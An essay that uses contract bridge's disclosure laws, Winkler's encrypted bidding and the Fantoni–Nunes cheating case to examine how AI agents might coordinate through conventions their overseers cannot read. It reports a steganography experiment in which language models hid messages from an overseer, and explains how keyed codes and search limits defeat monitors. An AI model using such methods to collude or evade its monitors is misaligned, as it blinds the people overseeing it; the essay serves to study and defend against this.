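# Preventing AI agents from coordinating through conventions that humans cannot inspect: lessons from contract bridge

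## How bridge partners signal, and why AI agents raise the same problem

Contract bridge is a card game for four people in two partnerships. Partners cannot see each other's cards and may inform each other only through the bids they make and the cards they play. They can give those bids and plays their own meanings, as long as their opponents can find out what those meanings are. Harold Vanderbilt set out the rules in 1925, and the game's organisers have since had to write laws about these meanings and deal with pairs who kept theirs secret.

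Companies now run AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) in groups as well as individually. Agents in a group have to exchange information, and people can usually read their messages. But if two agents share a rule that gives the wording or timing of a message a meaning no human has learned, a supervisor can understand every word and still miss some of the information they exchange.

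Such a shared rule, which links a signal to a meaning or an action, is a convention, whether the parties agreed on it in words or it grew out of practice. (Bridge players use the word more narrowly, for agreements about artificial bids.) The channel for the signal can be anything one party can vary and another can observe, such as words, prices, timing or the angle at which a card lies on the table.

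### The game

The players sit as North, East, South and West, and North and South play as partners against East and West. Each player receives thirteen cards from an ordinary pack of 52 and sees only those.

The players first hold an auction, taking turns clockwise to pass, bid, double or redouble. Doubling and redoubling raise the stakes. A bid names a number from one to seven and either a suit or "no trump". It is an offer to win that many tricks plus six, with the named suit, if any, as trumps. A trick is a round in which each player lays down one card and the best card wins; a trump beats any card of another suit. Each bid must outrank the one before, so fewer bids remain available as the auction goes on. Once someone has bid, three passes in a row end the auction, and the last bid becomes the contract. The player on the winning side who first named the contract's suit becomes the declarer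 and has to win the promised tricks.

The defender on the declarer's left begins play with the opening lead, knowing only the auction and their own thirteen cards. The declarer's partner then lays their hand, called the dummy, face up on the table, and the declarer plays its cards. Everyone can see the dummy, but the two defenders still cannot see each other's cards. They help each other by choosing among cards that would do equally well in the trick. For example, a defender who plays a needlessly high card in a suit may be asking their partner to continue that suit.

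Most tournaments use duplicate bridge, in which several tables play the same deals and the organisers compare how each pair did with the same cards. This removes much of the luck. Many events convert the difference in score into international match points, or IMPs. At top events, a screen runs diagonally across the table so that partners cannot see each other frown or nod. Such gestures would give unauthorised information, bridge's term for information from a partner that did not come through legal calls and plays.

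Here is a short auction in which East and West pass throughout.

| Call | Face value | What the partners mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| North: one spade | 7 tricks, spades as trumps | A reasonable hand with length in spades |
| South: three spades | 9 tricks, spades as trumps | Support for spades |
| North: four no trump | 10 tricks, no trumps | How many aces do you hold? |
| South: five diamonds | 11 tricks, diamonds as trumps | One ace |
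| North: six spades | 12 tricks, spades as trumps | The same as its face value |

The last question and answer are the Blackwood convention, which Easley Blackwood devised in 1933. South's five diamonds shows one ace, whatever South holds in diamonds. If North holds two aces, North now knows that the partnership is missing only one and that twelve tricks are possible. Had South bid five clubs, showing no aces, North would have stopped at five spades. East, who must make the opening lead, would misjudge South's hand if nobody had explained the code.

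Players do this because high contracts earn large bonuses, and low bids are often more useful as messages than as contracts. Lockhart, Burch and colleagues note in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020) that some partnerships keep hundreds of pages of notes on what their bids mean, and that people have devised many incompatible systems. The code varies even within Blackwood. In the version most tournament players now use, which counts the king of trumps as a fifth ace, five clubs shows none or three aces and five diamonds shows one or four. Other pairs swap those two answers.

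### Why a code can be arbitrary

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how words could have conventional meanings when nobody ever met to agree on them. The people at the first such meeting would already have needed a language. Lewis argued that a convention can exist without agreement if each person follows it because they expect the others to, and does best by following it as long as the others do. For example, drivers keep left where they expect other drivers to keep left.

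Lewis described signaling as a game between a sender and a receiver. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2013) works through his example of a helper who stands behind a truck and gestures while the driver steers into a narrow space. The helper can see where the truck has to go (the state) and gestures (the signal), and the driver turns the wheel (the act). In Lewis's version, both gain if the act fits the state, and neither gains otherwise.

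A gesture has no inherent meaning. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, treats this as a symmetry of the game. If a sender and a receiver understand each other perfectly and both switch the signals around in the same way, they do exactly as well as before. Any mapping from signals to meanings therefore works if both sides follow it and different meanings get different signals. With *m* signals and *n* states, Dassiou and Glycopantis count *m*!/(*m* − *n*)! possible codes. Two signals and two states allow two codes, and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) presents both: signal 0 for state 0 and signal 1 for state 1, or the reverse. Four signals and four states allow 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes. Adding two spare signals raises the number to 360.

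The parties do not have to be clever to find one of these codes. Skyrms describes simple learners modelled as urns of coloured balls. The sender has an urn for each state and draws a ball from it to choose a signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal and draws a ball from it to choose an act. Whenever the act fits the state, each adds another ball of the colour it drew to the same urn. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, the pair provably arrives at a perfect code with probability one. Chance determines which of the two possible codes they reach. Neither learner proposes a code, so an eavesdropper would have no agreement to overhear.

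Suppose that a third person sees only the signals. If the four meanings come up at random and equally often, even a very long list of signals fits all 24 codes equally well. Unequal frequencies help, which is how people solve newspaper cryptograms. The observer learns more by also seeing the states or the acts. Matching one signal with its state cuts the 24 codes to 6, matching a second leaves 2, and matching a third identifies the code. After a bridge deal, investigators can compare all four hands with what the players did. It may be much harder to recover what an AI agent knew or was aiming at when it sent a message.

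That arithmetic also assumes that the observer knows where to look. In a real case, the investigator doesn't know whether the signal is in the choice of card or the pace of play, or which fact about the hand it stands for, and with enough candidates some will fit by chance. If a signal has two forms and a feature of the hand is present half the time, a proposed link between them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten deals by luck. Someone who tries a thousand such links should expect about one to fit. So a suspected code has to hold for new observations that played no part in suggesting it.

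Bids are somewhat more constrained than Lewis's signals. Lockhart and colleagues call them grounded because each bid leaves less room for later bids and may become the contract, so an opponent can rule out some meanings by common sense. A defender's choice between two small cards often has no such consequences, and the angle at which a card is laid on the table has none.

### Four ways to end up in step

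When two players' actions fit together suspiciously well, two of the four possible explanations involve an agreement made in words. The players may have an open agreement like Blackwood, which they explained to their opponents, or a hidden code, which they explained to nobody.

Partners may also have an implicit understanding, a convention they never stated but have come to rely on through experience. Lewis borrows Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, each adjusting to the other's stroke. In bridge, a player may notice over many evenings that their partner makes a certain bid on weaker hands than the textbook allows, and start to allow for it. Although the two have never discussed the habit, they know more than their opponents about what the bid means. Law 40 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge therefore counts implicit agreements as partnership understandings, along with spoken ones.

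Finally, players may act alike without sharing a convention. Two defenders who learned from the same book will often lead the same card from the same hand. This matters more for AI agents than for people, because two copies of one model have the same training and will tend to make similar choices without communicating.

An experiment can sometimes identify parallel behaviour. If the experimenter changes what one player does and keeps everything else the same, a player who is merely behaving in parallel will carry on as before. The same experiment cannot distinguish a hidden code from an implicit understanding, because the two can produce identical behaviour and differ only in their history. Both harm the opponents equally, and both are undisclosed conventions so long as the people affected have not heard of them and cannot reasonably infer them. This seems to me the strongest reason to write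 rules about disclosure rather than intent.

### Collusion between AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This is broader than the usual meaning of collusion, which is secretive cooperation at a third party's expense, typically in breach of a law or rule. They note that it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading program, and that existing law may not cover what such programs do. Their definition also covers agents that were never rivals and share an aim that people do not want them to pursue.

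Economists and lawyers commonly call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Hammond and colleagues think this distinction may break down for agents whose communication looks very different from ours. Two pricing programs that learn to keep prices high may never exchange a message. But if a price cut by one reliably prompts a particular response from the other, the cut acts as a signal, as in the signalling game, and it would be odd not to count it as communication just because it isn't in words.

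The definition depends on the word "unwanted", so somebody has to decide which cooperation is wanted and whose wishes count. Bridge has laws for this, but the operator of a group of agents may have to write the rules from scratch. Secrecy and harm can also occur separately. Two delivery-scheduling agents might share a private shorthand that hurts nobody, and two sellers' programs might openly coordinate to overcharge customers.

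Language models can hide messages when asked to. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could recover it without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Success rose significantly when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, just as bridge partners with a private agreement know something their opponents don't. These models are now old and were following instructions, so the figures don't show how often today's agents would hide messages unprompted. The possibility is still a problem for plans that rely on one AI system to check another, since the check is worth little if the two cooperate.

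Banning coordination would not help. Bridge would no longer be a partnership game without it, and Lockhart and colleagues observe that results are likely to be very poor if only one partner departs from the agreed language. Teams of agents also need to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues list miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as a separate danger. Bridge lets partners coordinate but regulates how they do it. Partners disclose their agreements before play and again during the deal, and the organisers forbid some agreements.

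### Judging a detector

Rules of this kind need a monitor, which can be a person, a program or a model that examines agents' messages, actions or internal states for collusion. Monitors sometimes flag an innocent pair or group as colluding (a false positive), and parallel behaviour is an obvious cause.

The chance that a flagged pair is colluding depends on the base rate, the share of all examined pairs that collude. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs (1%) collude, and a test catches 90% of the colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. It flags 90 colluding pairs and 495 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the flagged pairs are colluding. If 20% of all pairs colluded, that figure would rise to about 82%.

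Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but easy to misread as a measure of proof. With an AUROC of 0.9, an average of 990 of the 9,900 innocent pairs in the example would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen guilty pair.

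## The duty to disclose in the Laws of Duplicate Bridge

Bridge players must explain their own conventions, so their opponents do not have to rely entirely on detecting them. The World Bridge Federation (WBF) writes the Laws of Duplicate Bridge. National and regional bodies called Regulating Authorities add detailed regulations, and a tournament director applies both at each event. A pair that hides an understanding can lose its score on a deal even if the director believes the pair meant no harm.

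### What partners have to explain

Law 40, *Partnership Understandings*, requires partners to make both their explicit and implicit understandings available to their opponents (English text published by the Polish bridge federation, PZBS). A pair therefore can't excuse a hidden meaning by proving they never discussed the bid.

Information that partners convey through their understandings must come from the calls, plays and conditions of the current deal. Players may combine it with the legal auction and the cards they have seen. They may make any call or play without warning anyone, provided it is not based on an undisclosed understanding. An agreed meaning must be the same for both partners. North and South can't agree that one spade shows a strong hand when North bids it and a weak one when South does, although South may be the bolder player by temperament.

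Law 40 leaves the method of disclosure to the Regulating Authority, which may require a system card and alerts. A system card is a written summary of a pair's methods. The opponents may read it before the auction and at their own turns during the bidding and play, but the pair generally may not consult its own card until the deal is over. An alert is a warning, usually from the bidder's partner, that a call has a meaning the opponents may not expect. The opponents can then ask what the call means. Under the English Bridge Union's *White Book* (2022), a player alerts by showing a special card, or by tapping the table or saying "alert" if there are no cards for this purpose.

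Some methods are hard to cope with even after a full explanation. Law 40 lets the Regulating Authority label an understanding "special" if a significant number of players in the tournament may not readily understand and anticipate it. Artificial calls such as Blackwood count as special unless the authority decides otherwise. The authority has unrestricted power to allow special understandings, forbid them or attach conditions to them.

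In practice, authorities have used it against methods that take a long time to prepare for. The WBF's category of highly unusual methods includes systems in which an opening pass promises a good hand, the reverse of its normal meaning. Another category, brown sticker conventions, includes certain weak opening bids that do not identify a long suit. Bridge Great Britain defines these conventions in a separate appendix to its match rules. Organisers often confine such methods to long matches, because a complete explanation is of little use to opponents who play only two deals against a pair before changing tables.

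When opponents ask about a bid, the bidder's partner must disclose all special information that comes from the partnership's agreements or experience, but not inferences from matters generally known to bridge players. For example, a player need not point out that someone who passed at their first turn is unlikely to hold a very strong hand. But if their partner tends to pass with hands that most people would bid, the player must tell the opponents.

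The English Bridge Union describes general inferences as those a new partner could make without any prior discussion. So if a competent stranger could take a player's seat and read the bid equally well, there is nothing special to disclose. A player who has no agreement about a bid should say so and not announce how they intend to treat it. These rules assume that players can put their understandings into words, which is a problem for programs that learn their own bidding.

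### How a repeated bluff becomes an agreement

The Laws permit players to deceive their opponents. A player may bid spades while holding hardly any, a deliberate and gross misstatement of the hand known as a psychic bid, or psyche. Under Law 40C1, players may depart from their announced methods as long as their partner has no more reason than the opponents to be aware of the departure. They do not have to disclose it afterwards.

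Suppose North deals and passes, East passes, and South holds a very weak hand. West, who has yet to bid, probably has a strong one. South opens one spade with only two spades, hoping to make the auction harder for West. The first time this happens, the bluff is fair because North also believes the bid and may raise spades, leaving the partnership in a terrible contract.

Suppose South has opened the bidding in this position 40 times and was bluffing on eight of them. North has seen all 40 and can estimate the chance of a bluff at about 20%, while opponents who have never met South might estimate it at 2%. North therefore has more reason than they do to expect a bluff, although neither partner has ever mentioned the habit. Under Law 40C1, repeated deviations lead to an implicit understanding, which becomes part of the pair's methods and must be disclosed. North can meet this duty by telling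 the opponents that South has bluffed in this position about one time in five.

Law 40C1 does not specify how many bluffs it takes to create an understanding between partners. A director is unlikely to have a record of 40 auctions and can't inspect the memory of North, the bluffer's partner, so the English Bridge Union concentrates on what North does next. If North has a hand that would normally call for a jump to three spades but passes, North appears to have allowed for the bluff, which players call fielding. The director compares North's action with what players of similar standard would do and disregards intent. The *White Book* concedes that such a ruling will upset some players. Their reaction is understandable, because an honest player with an odd hunch can receive the same ruling as someone who remembered the last eight bluffs.

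Directors use three colours to grade the evidence that a psyche reflects a concealed understanding. Most psyches are green, which means nothing looks wrong. An amber psyche gives some evidence, but not enough to change the score. A red psyche gives enough evidence on a single deal to change it. If a pair makes two similar amber psyches, both automatically become red.

That last rule is a crude way of accumulating evidence. If an innocent player would make such a suspicious choice one time in five, two independent choices would both be suspicious one time in 25. But the choices may not be independent. North may be a cautious bidder who often passes where others would raise, and that innocent habit would explain both. The Union does let the bluffer's partner explain in writing, and warns that players who fail to raise their partner and offer no explanation must expect a ruling of fielding.

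Under the 2022 rules, the director normally cancels the result of a red psyche and awards the opponents 60% and the offending pair 40%, or gives the opponents 3 IMPs in a team match. If the opponents already did at least that well, their result stands. The offenders also receive a penalty, normally 25% of a deal's score or 6 IMPs, or one point in events that convert results to victory points. The Union's *White Book Changes 2025* (2025) linked this part of the rules to a new paragraph.

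Disclosure may not make the habit legal. The English Bridge Union forbids systematic bluffing. A pair that properly discloses South's tendency therefore avoids a penalty for fielding, but may still receive one for playing an illegal method. South is safest bluffing so rarely, and in such varied positions, that North learns nothing useful.

Forgetfulness can produce an understanding in the same way. The *White Book* discusses a pair who have agreed in writing that a bid shows spades and diamonds. North sometimes forgets and makes the bid with clubs, and South, knowing this, allows for the mistake. The director may rule that the bid means "either spades and diamonds, or clubs", regardless of what is written on the system card. The pair has then given its opponents a wrong explanation. It has also played an illegal convention, because the English rules do not permit that method at the level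 of event in the example.

### Unauthorised information

The disclosure rules cover the meanings that partners attach to legal calls and plays. *Law 73* (2024) prohibits almost every other form of communication between partners, including emphasis, mannerism, and deliberate haste or hesitation.

Players can't entirely avoid hesitating over hard decisions, so Law 73 does not treat an unintentional change of pace as an offence. The opponents may draw conclusions from it at their own risk, but the player's partner must carefully avoid taking advantage of it. Law 16 makes this duty more exact by barring a player from choosing an action that unauthorised information suggests over another reasonable choice (a "logical alternative").

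The WBF Laws Committee's *Commentary on the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2019) gives an example in which South hesitates before bidding six diamonds. North then bids seven, and South wins all thirteen tricks. The hesitation suggests that South considered bidding more, so the director has to decide whether North could reasonably have passed. If so, the pair receives the score for six diamonds with one extra trick and loses the large bonus for bidding seven.

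North may honestly have intended to bid seven all along. The director doesn't have to settle this, and can instead ask other players what they would have done. The committee recommends consulting at least five players of a similar standard, who see North's cards and the auction but don't know about the hesitation. If some of them choose a different call, the director may disallow North's choice even if most of them would have made it too.

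Bridge organisers also try to stop the information from reaching the partner. Players make their calls with printed cards from a bidding box, which removes tone of voice. At events with screens, North and East sit on one side and South and West on the other, and they pass their bidding cards under the screen on a tray. When the tray comes back late, the players waiting for it cannot easily tell which of the two players across the screen was thinking.

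Screens also stop disclosure from passing information between partners. Without a screen, North hears South explain North's bid to the opponents, and so learns whether South has understood it. This is unauthorised information, which the English Bridge Union says is common after a mistaken bid. With a screen, each player explains bids in writing to the opponent on their side of the screen, and their partner can't see the explanation.

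The physical barriers don't block all communication. A hatch in the screen opens during play, so partners can see each other's cards on the table and how they lie. After the discovery in 2015 that some world-class pairs appeared to have regularly exchanged illicit information, the WBF Laws Committee emphasised that players should carry out manual tasks uniformly. The backs of the cards must now be symmetrical, because a logo that points up or down could carry a message. The board, a tray that holds the four hands, must stay in its proper position until play ends. Players also have to mix their cards before returning them to the board, so that the next table can't learn anything from the order.

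These rules remove the variation that a channel needs to carry information, so they work whether or not anyone has discovered a code. Rules can't remove the variation in bids and card play without abolishing the game.

### Adjusting scores and punishing players

Law 12 requires the director to adjust the score on a particular deal to remove any advantage the offenders gained and compensate the other side for its loss. The director doesn't have to find that anyone acted deliberately, and most cases involve only a forgotten alert or a careless explanation.

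When a pair receives a wrong explanation, the director has to estimate what would have happened if the explanation had been correct. In one of the WBF Laws Committee's examples, the misinformed pair fails in three no trump when it could have made six diamonds. If about half the players polled would have reached six diamonds, the director multiplies 50% by 1.2, to give the misinformed pair the benefit of the doubt, and bases 60% of its new score on that contract. The rest comes from the less successful contracts it might have reached. The committee chose the factor of 1.2 because, with only five people in the poll, one change of mind shifts the result by 20 percentage points.

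Removing the offenders' gain is separate from compensating the victims. In another example, West makes an illegal bid after East's hesitation, and North and South respond with a reckless gamble and lose 11 IMPs. Their loss stands because it resulted from their own gamble, but East and West receive only the 4 IMPs they would have won without the infraction.

An adjustment is a poor deterrent to someone who cheats on purpose. Suppose a hidden understanding gains 5 IMPs each time it goes unnoticed, and directors catch one use in five. If they only cancel the gain from the uses they catch, the pair still gains an average of 4 IMPs per use. With a gain of *g*, a chance *p* of detection and an extra penalty of *F*, the average return is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*. In this example, *F* has to exceed 20 IMPs before the pair loses on average. The English Bridge Union's standard penalty for a red psyche is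 6 IMPs, in addition to the 3 for the adjustment, so deterring a determined cheat requires the threat of suspension or expulsion.

Those sanctions belong to the disciplinary process. In *Regulation and Conduct*, the English Bridge Union announced that it was splitting its Laws and Ethics Committee after its 2024 annual meeting. A Conduct Committee and a Regulation Committee took over its work.

Discipline has traditionally required proof that players communicated on purpose. The 2017 version of Law 73 called exchanging information through prearranged, illicit methods "the gravest possible offence". "Prearranged" implies that two people agreed in advance, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport had to interpret the provision in the Fantoni–Nunes case. The WBF then announced, in *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023), that revised Laws 73 and 89 would take effect on 1 January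 2024. The revised Law 73 dropped the sentence about the gravest offence.

The new Law 89, which PZBS publishes as *Prohibited Behaviour and Reprehensible Conduct*, makes it an offence to convey, or attempt to convey, information to a partner by prohibited means. It expressly allows a finding of wrongdoing to be based on a statistically significant correlation between a player's manner or behaviour and their own cards, or between a player's anomalous choices and the cards of their partner or an opponent. It doesn't matter whether the pair gained on the deals in question or whether the partner acted on the information.

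The distinction between adjustment and discipline is therefore less clear than it used to be. Words such as "attempt" still imply a purpose, but a disciplinary body may now infer wrongdoing from a pattern without finding the agreement behind it. This creates some tension with Law 73, which excuses unintentional changes of pace. An honest player who always thinks longer with difficult hands will also show a correlation between behaviour and cards, and over enough deals it will be statistically significant. A tribunal can acquit that player, because Law 89 provides only that a correlation may be grounds for a finding, but the law gives no guidance on how to distinguish an honest player from a cheat.

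Players noticed the gap before the change took effect. A contributor to the forum thread *Change of Laws 73 and 89 per Januay 1st* (2023), who had once studied a good deal of statistics, did not know how an average club director was supposed to establish such a correlation, and argued that there should at least be standards for method, accuracy, precision and reliability. The objection is strong, because a significance test measures how surprising a pattern would be if there were no connection between behaviour and cards, not whether a player was signalling.

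The 2027 Laws may address this, but no text had appeared by early December 2026. In *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027*, Laurie Kelso, the secretary of the WBF Laws Committee, invited proposals by 30 June 2023 and wrote that the committee was inclined to concentrate on wording and layout. The European Bridge League specified the 2017 Laws, as amended in 2024, for a women's event in 2026.

### Encrypted bids and signals

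A pair can comply with the duty to explain its methods and still send a message that its opponents can't read. The mathematician Peter Winkler showed how in *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence*. Everybody knows the rule for interpreting the message, but the rule depends on a key, a fact that only the partners know.

Winkler begins with three cards, the king, queen and knave of spades, dealt one each to players A, B and C. A wants to send B the answer to a yes-or-no question while C listens. If C reveals that he holds the knave, A can announce that the answer is yes if A holds the king and no if A holds the queen. B holds the other card, so B can work out the answer, but C can't. Winkler calls this a passive key because an opponent supplied it.

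Partners can also try to create an active key. A, holding the king, announces that he has either the king or the queen. If B replies that he also has one of the two, they have a key. If B holds the knave instead, the attempt fails and A doesn't send the message. Bridge players have few bids to spare for this, so Winkler looked for bids that would both help them choose a contract and establish a key.

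One of his conventions starts when West opens one spade and East responds three no trump. By agreement, East's bid shows support for spades and either the ace or the king of trumps. If West holds the other top trump and is interested in a high contract, both partners now know who has which, but their opponents don't. West then bids four diamonds to give a message about "control" in diamonds, meaning a holding such as the ace or king that stops the opponents from taking the first two tricks in the suit. The bid's meaning depends on whether West holds the ace or the king of trumps.

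| West's top trump | Does West control diamonds? | Does West bid four diamonds? |
|---|---|---|
| King | Yes | Yes |
| King | No | No |
| Ace | Yes | No |
| Ace | No | Yes |

Let *m* be 1 if West controls diamonds, *k* be 1 if West holds the trump ace, and *b* be 1 if West bids four diamonds; each is otherwise 0. The table is then the exclusive-or function, *b* = *m* ⊕ *k*, which is 1 when exactly one of *m* and *k* is 1. East knows *k* and recovers the message as *m* = *b* ⊕ *k*. If *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of *m*, an opponent who sees *b* learns nothing about *m*. Cryptographers use the same operation in the one-time pad.

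In Winkler's example, East returns to four spades and everyone passes. North, who holds the kings of hearts and diamonds, has to lead. Winkler gives two possible layouts of the East and West cards. In one, West has the trump ace and East-West are weak in diamonds; in the other, West has the trump king and they are weak in hearts. North should attack the weak suit, but the auction is identical in both cases. Winkler notes that encryption doesn't protect against good guessers, and North will often guess right. In a real deal, the two layouts also won't be exactly equally likely.

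Defenders can encrypt their card play as well. A contributor to the 2013 forum thread *encrypted signal* describes a case in which the defenders know that one of them has three trumps and the other two. To show an honour (a high card) in the suit, the opening leader plays a low card and then a high one if they hold two trumps, and reverses the order if they hold three. Their partner can read the signal by counting their own trumps, but the declarer can't read it until they have drawn the defenders' trumps.

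The computer scientists Fischer and Wright (1993) credited Winkler's conventions when they studied how groups could obtain secret keys from dealt cards. Each player knows that nobody else holds the cards in their own hand, and players can use this private information to make a key.

In the forum thread *Encrypted bidding*, a player from Melbourne, DinDIP (2010), reported that the American, Australian and world federations explicitly banned encrypted signals, and asked whether the bans also covered encrypted bidding. A contributor to the 2012 thread *Encrypted Signals* pointed out that the Laws themselves do not prohibit encrypted signals, but most local organisations had banned them. They can do so because they have unrestricted power over special understandings. The English Bridge Union allowed an exception, which a player quoted in the 2012 thread *a strange laws theory problem*. Defenders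 could show how many cards they held in a suit in place of another common signal, but only in specifically defined situations and if they fully disclosed the method.

Winkler defends encryption by arguing that the Laws don't require players to reveal what they can deduce from their own cards. In ordinary bridge, for example, if North holds three aces and South's reply to Blackwood shows one, North knows which ace South holds and needn't tell the opponents. Law 40 also entitles players to use information from the cards they have seen. A contributor to a 2018 thread, also called *Encrypted bidding*, added that supporters of the method take their key from earlier legal bids and don't propose to use coughs or table numbers.

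The case against encrypted bidding is that opponents need the message as well as the rule. When East explains four diamonds as "the trump king with a diamond control, or the trump ace without one", the explanation is complete and accurate, but North still can't use it to choose a lead. If the duty to disclose exists so that both sides can interpret the bidding, encryption defeats its purpose. I find this more persuasive than Winkler's argument as a reason for a ban, although it doesn't make encryption cheating where no ban exists. The Blackwood inference arises by accident of the deal, while the key-card raise is designed to withhold information.

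That distinction is hard to write into a regulation. In the 2013 thread, a player called rbforster complained that the rules define encrypted signals very poorly and that everyone uses methods that fit the description. The ban is also hard to enforce. A contributor to *Encrypted Signals* observed that pairs who used encryption when it was legal would have admitted it if asked, but pairs who use it now will not. They can claim to play their small cards at random, which is practically indistinguishable from encryption at the table.

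Investigators who could see all four hands would still miss the code if they looked only for correlations with single facts. Suppose the opening leader is equally likely to hold two or three trumps, whether or not they have an honour in the suit. The order of their cards will then be uncorrelated with the honour, and also with the number of trumps if the leader has an honour half the time. The two facts together determine the order. An investigator with a thousand yes-or-no facts about a deal would have to test 499,500 pairs. After ten deals, nearly 500 pairs would still fit by chance, and it would take 26 deals to bring the expected number below 0.01.

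## The Fantoni–Nunes case: proving that a secret code exists

In 2015 the Italians Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes were the world's two top-ranked players. That September, other players publicly accused them of using the angle of a card laid on the table to tell each other about their hands. The alleged code had two signals and no key, so it should have been much easier to prove than an encrypted one. Investigators had video of the play and a record of all four hands. They convinced an Italian tribunal and a European one, but the European case failed on appeal.

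The Court of Arbitration for Sport decided that appeal in *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018). The award records both sides' statistical arguments in detail.

### From a hunch to a charge

Fantoni and Nunes played for Monaco at the European Championships in Opatija, Croatia, in June 2014. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, later watched videos of the event. In the match against Russia, she noticed that the two seemed to place their opening leads unnaturally, sometimes vertically and sometimes horizontally. After watching the matches against Poland, the Netherlands and England, she proposed that a vertical card meant the leader still held an ace, king or queen in that suit, and a horizontal card meant the leader did not. She checked this idea on the matches against Norway and Sweden, and again on the Poland match.

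This would help the leader's partner, who often has to decide whether to return the suit or try another. An honour in the leader's hand is a good reason to return it.

Mevius sent her findings to the American expert Kit Woolsey without telling him which matches she had used. Woolsey examined ten of Monaco's 13 matches and extended the rule. In a contract with trumps, a vertical card could also be a singleton, the leader's only card in a side suit. A player who leads a singleton hopes to trump the next round, so also wants the suit continued. The extended rule correctly predicted the angle of 82 of 85 leads.

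The European Bridge League's investigators began with 323 cards that the pair had played in defence, and reported that the code was 97% accurate for leads and 85% accurate after the first trick. The League's statistical experts then studied only the opening leads. When the League brought its formal charge in April 2016, it had dropped the singleton rule and alleged only that vertical leads showed honours. In July its Disciplinary Committee banned each player for five years, banned them for life from playing together, and ordered each to pay €20,000 in costs.

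### The urn calculation

Nicolas Hammond, one of the League's three statistical experts, went through all 13 matches. Fantoni or Nunes had to make the opening lead on 114 deals. Hammond left out a deal on which all four players passed and another on which Fantoni had moved the card about, and classed each of the other 112 leads as vertical or horizontal, whichever was closer.

| Position of the card | Unseen honour | No unseen honour | Total |
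|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Horizontal | 3 | 62 | 65 |
| Total | 45 | 67 | 112 |

Imagine an urn that holds 112 balls, 45 blue (honour) and 67 red (no honour). If the angle of a card had nothing to do with the leader's honours, choosing the 47 vertical leads would be like drawing 47 balls without looking. On average, about 19 of them would be blue. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The chance of drawing exactly 42 blue balls and 5 red ones is then

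C(45, 42) × C(67, 5) ÷ C(112, 47) ≈ 1.48 × 10⁻²¹,

or about 1 in 6.75 × 10²⁰. Including the draws that would fit the code even better, with 43, 44 or 45 blue balls, changes the result by less than 1%.

Nicolas Hammond calculated the odds in a way that favoured the players. Four of the five vertical leads without an honour were singletons, and he counted them as failures, although Woolsey's rule would have counted them as successes. Without the seven singleton leads, the odds lengthen to about 1 in 6.7 × 10²³.

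This evidence rules out the explanation that the angle was unrelated to the honours, provided that Nicolas Hammond read the angles correctly and nobody had fitted the rule to these leads. It does not show whether the partner noticed the angle or whether the two had agreed on anything. A player who unconsciously straightened a card when pleased with a suit could produce the same table. It would be strange for both partners to have that habit, however, and the League stressed that the rule worked whichever of them was leading.

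### Codes fitted after the fact

Miguel Angel Canela, an expert for the players, objected that the League had tested its hypothesis on the data that suggested it. Mevius and Woolsey had found the pattern in the championship videos, and Nicolas Hammond's 112 leads came from the same championship.

To make the point, Canela presented a rival code. Under it, a card was placed vertically if the suit contained an ace and a four, contained a king, or had five cards but no jack, or if Nunes was leading a singleton. The League replied that this code would be useless at the table because the partner would have to guess which of four things a vertical card meant, and because the code changed depending on who was leading.

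This doesn't explain why such a peculiar rule fits at all. It fits partly because it overlaps with the League's rule, since a suit with a king usually has an unseen honour and so does a suit with an ace and a four. The other clauses can then account for vertical leads that the ace and king clauses miss. Choosing between the two codes would have required testing both on matches that had not been used to devise either one.

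Greg Lawler, another of the League's experts, instead made an allowance for the search. He used Woolsey's 82 fits out of 85 and supposed that a meaningless code had as much as a 60% chance of fitting each lead. The chance of 82 or more fits is then

Σ C(85, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁸⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 82 to 85,

which comes to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. If people had tried a million codes before finding this one, the chance that any of them would fit so well by luck is at most a million times greater, which is still less than 1 in 100 million.

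A million is a generous allowance for simple rules but not for rules like Canela's. Someone with a list of a thousand simple facts about a hand could make about 41 billion codes by joining any four of them with "or". Lawler's method would then give a limit of only about 1 in 5,600. The patterns that people briefly consider and reject while watching a video are also hard to count.

Fresh data make this counting unnecessary. The Disciplinary Committee agreed with the players on this point and ignored the matches that Mevius used. It relied on 64 leads from the other seven matches, against Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Israel and Romania. For the appeal, the League counted 63 leads in these matches and removed three singletons and a card that had changed position several times. The honour rule fitted all 59 remaining leads. The leader had an unseen honour on each of the 27 vertical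 leads and on none of the 32 horizontal ones. The chance of this, calculated by the urn method, is 1 in C(59, 27), or about 1 in 4.8 × 10¹⁶.

Woolsey had seen at least four of the seven matches before he proposed treating singletons separately, so the decision to remove them was partly based on the same data used in the test. But even if all three singletons had been vertical, and therefore failures for the honour rule, the odds would still be about 1 in 7 × 10¹³.

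The League also went back to the 2013 Bermuda Bowl, a world championship played before anyone had proposed the code. The rule fitted 19 of the 20 leads that Nicolas Hammond considered usable.

### Slanted cards and missing rules

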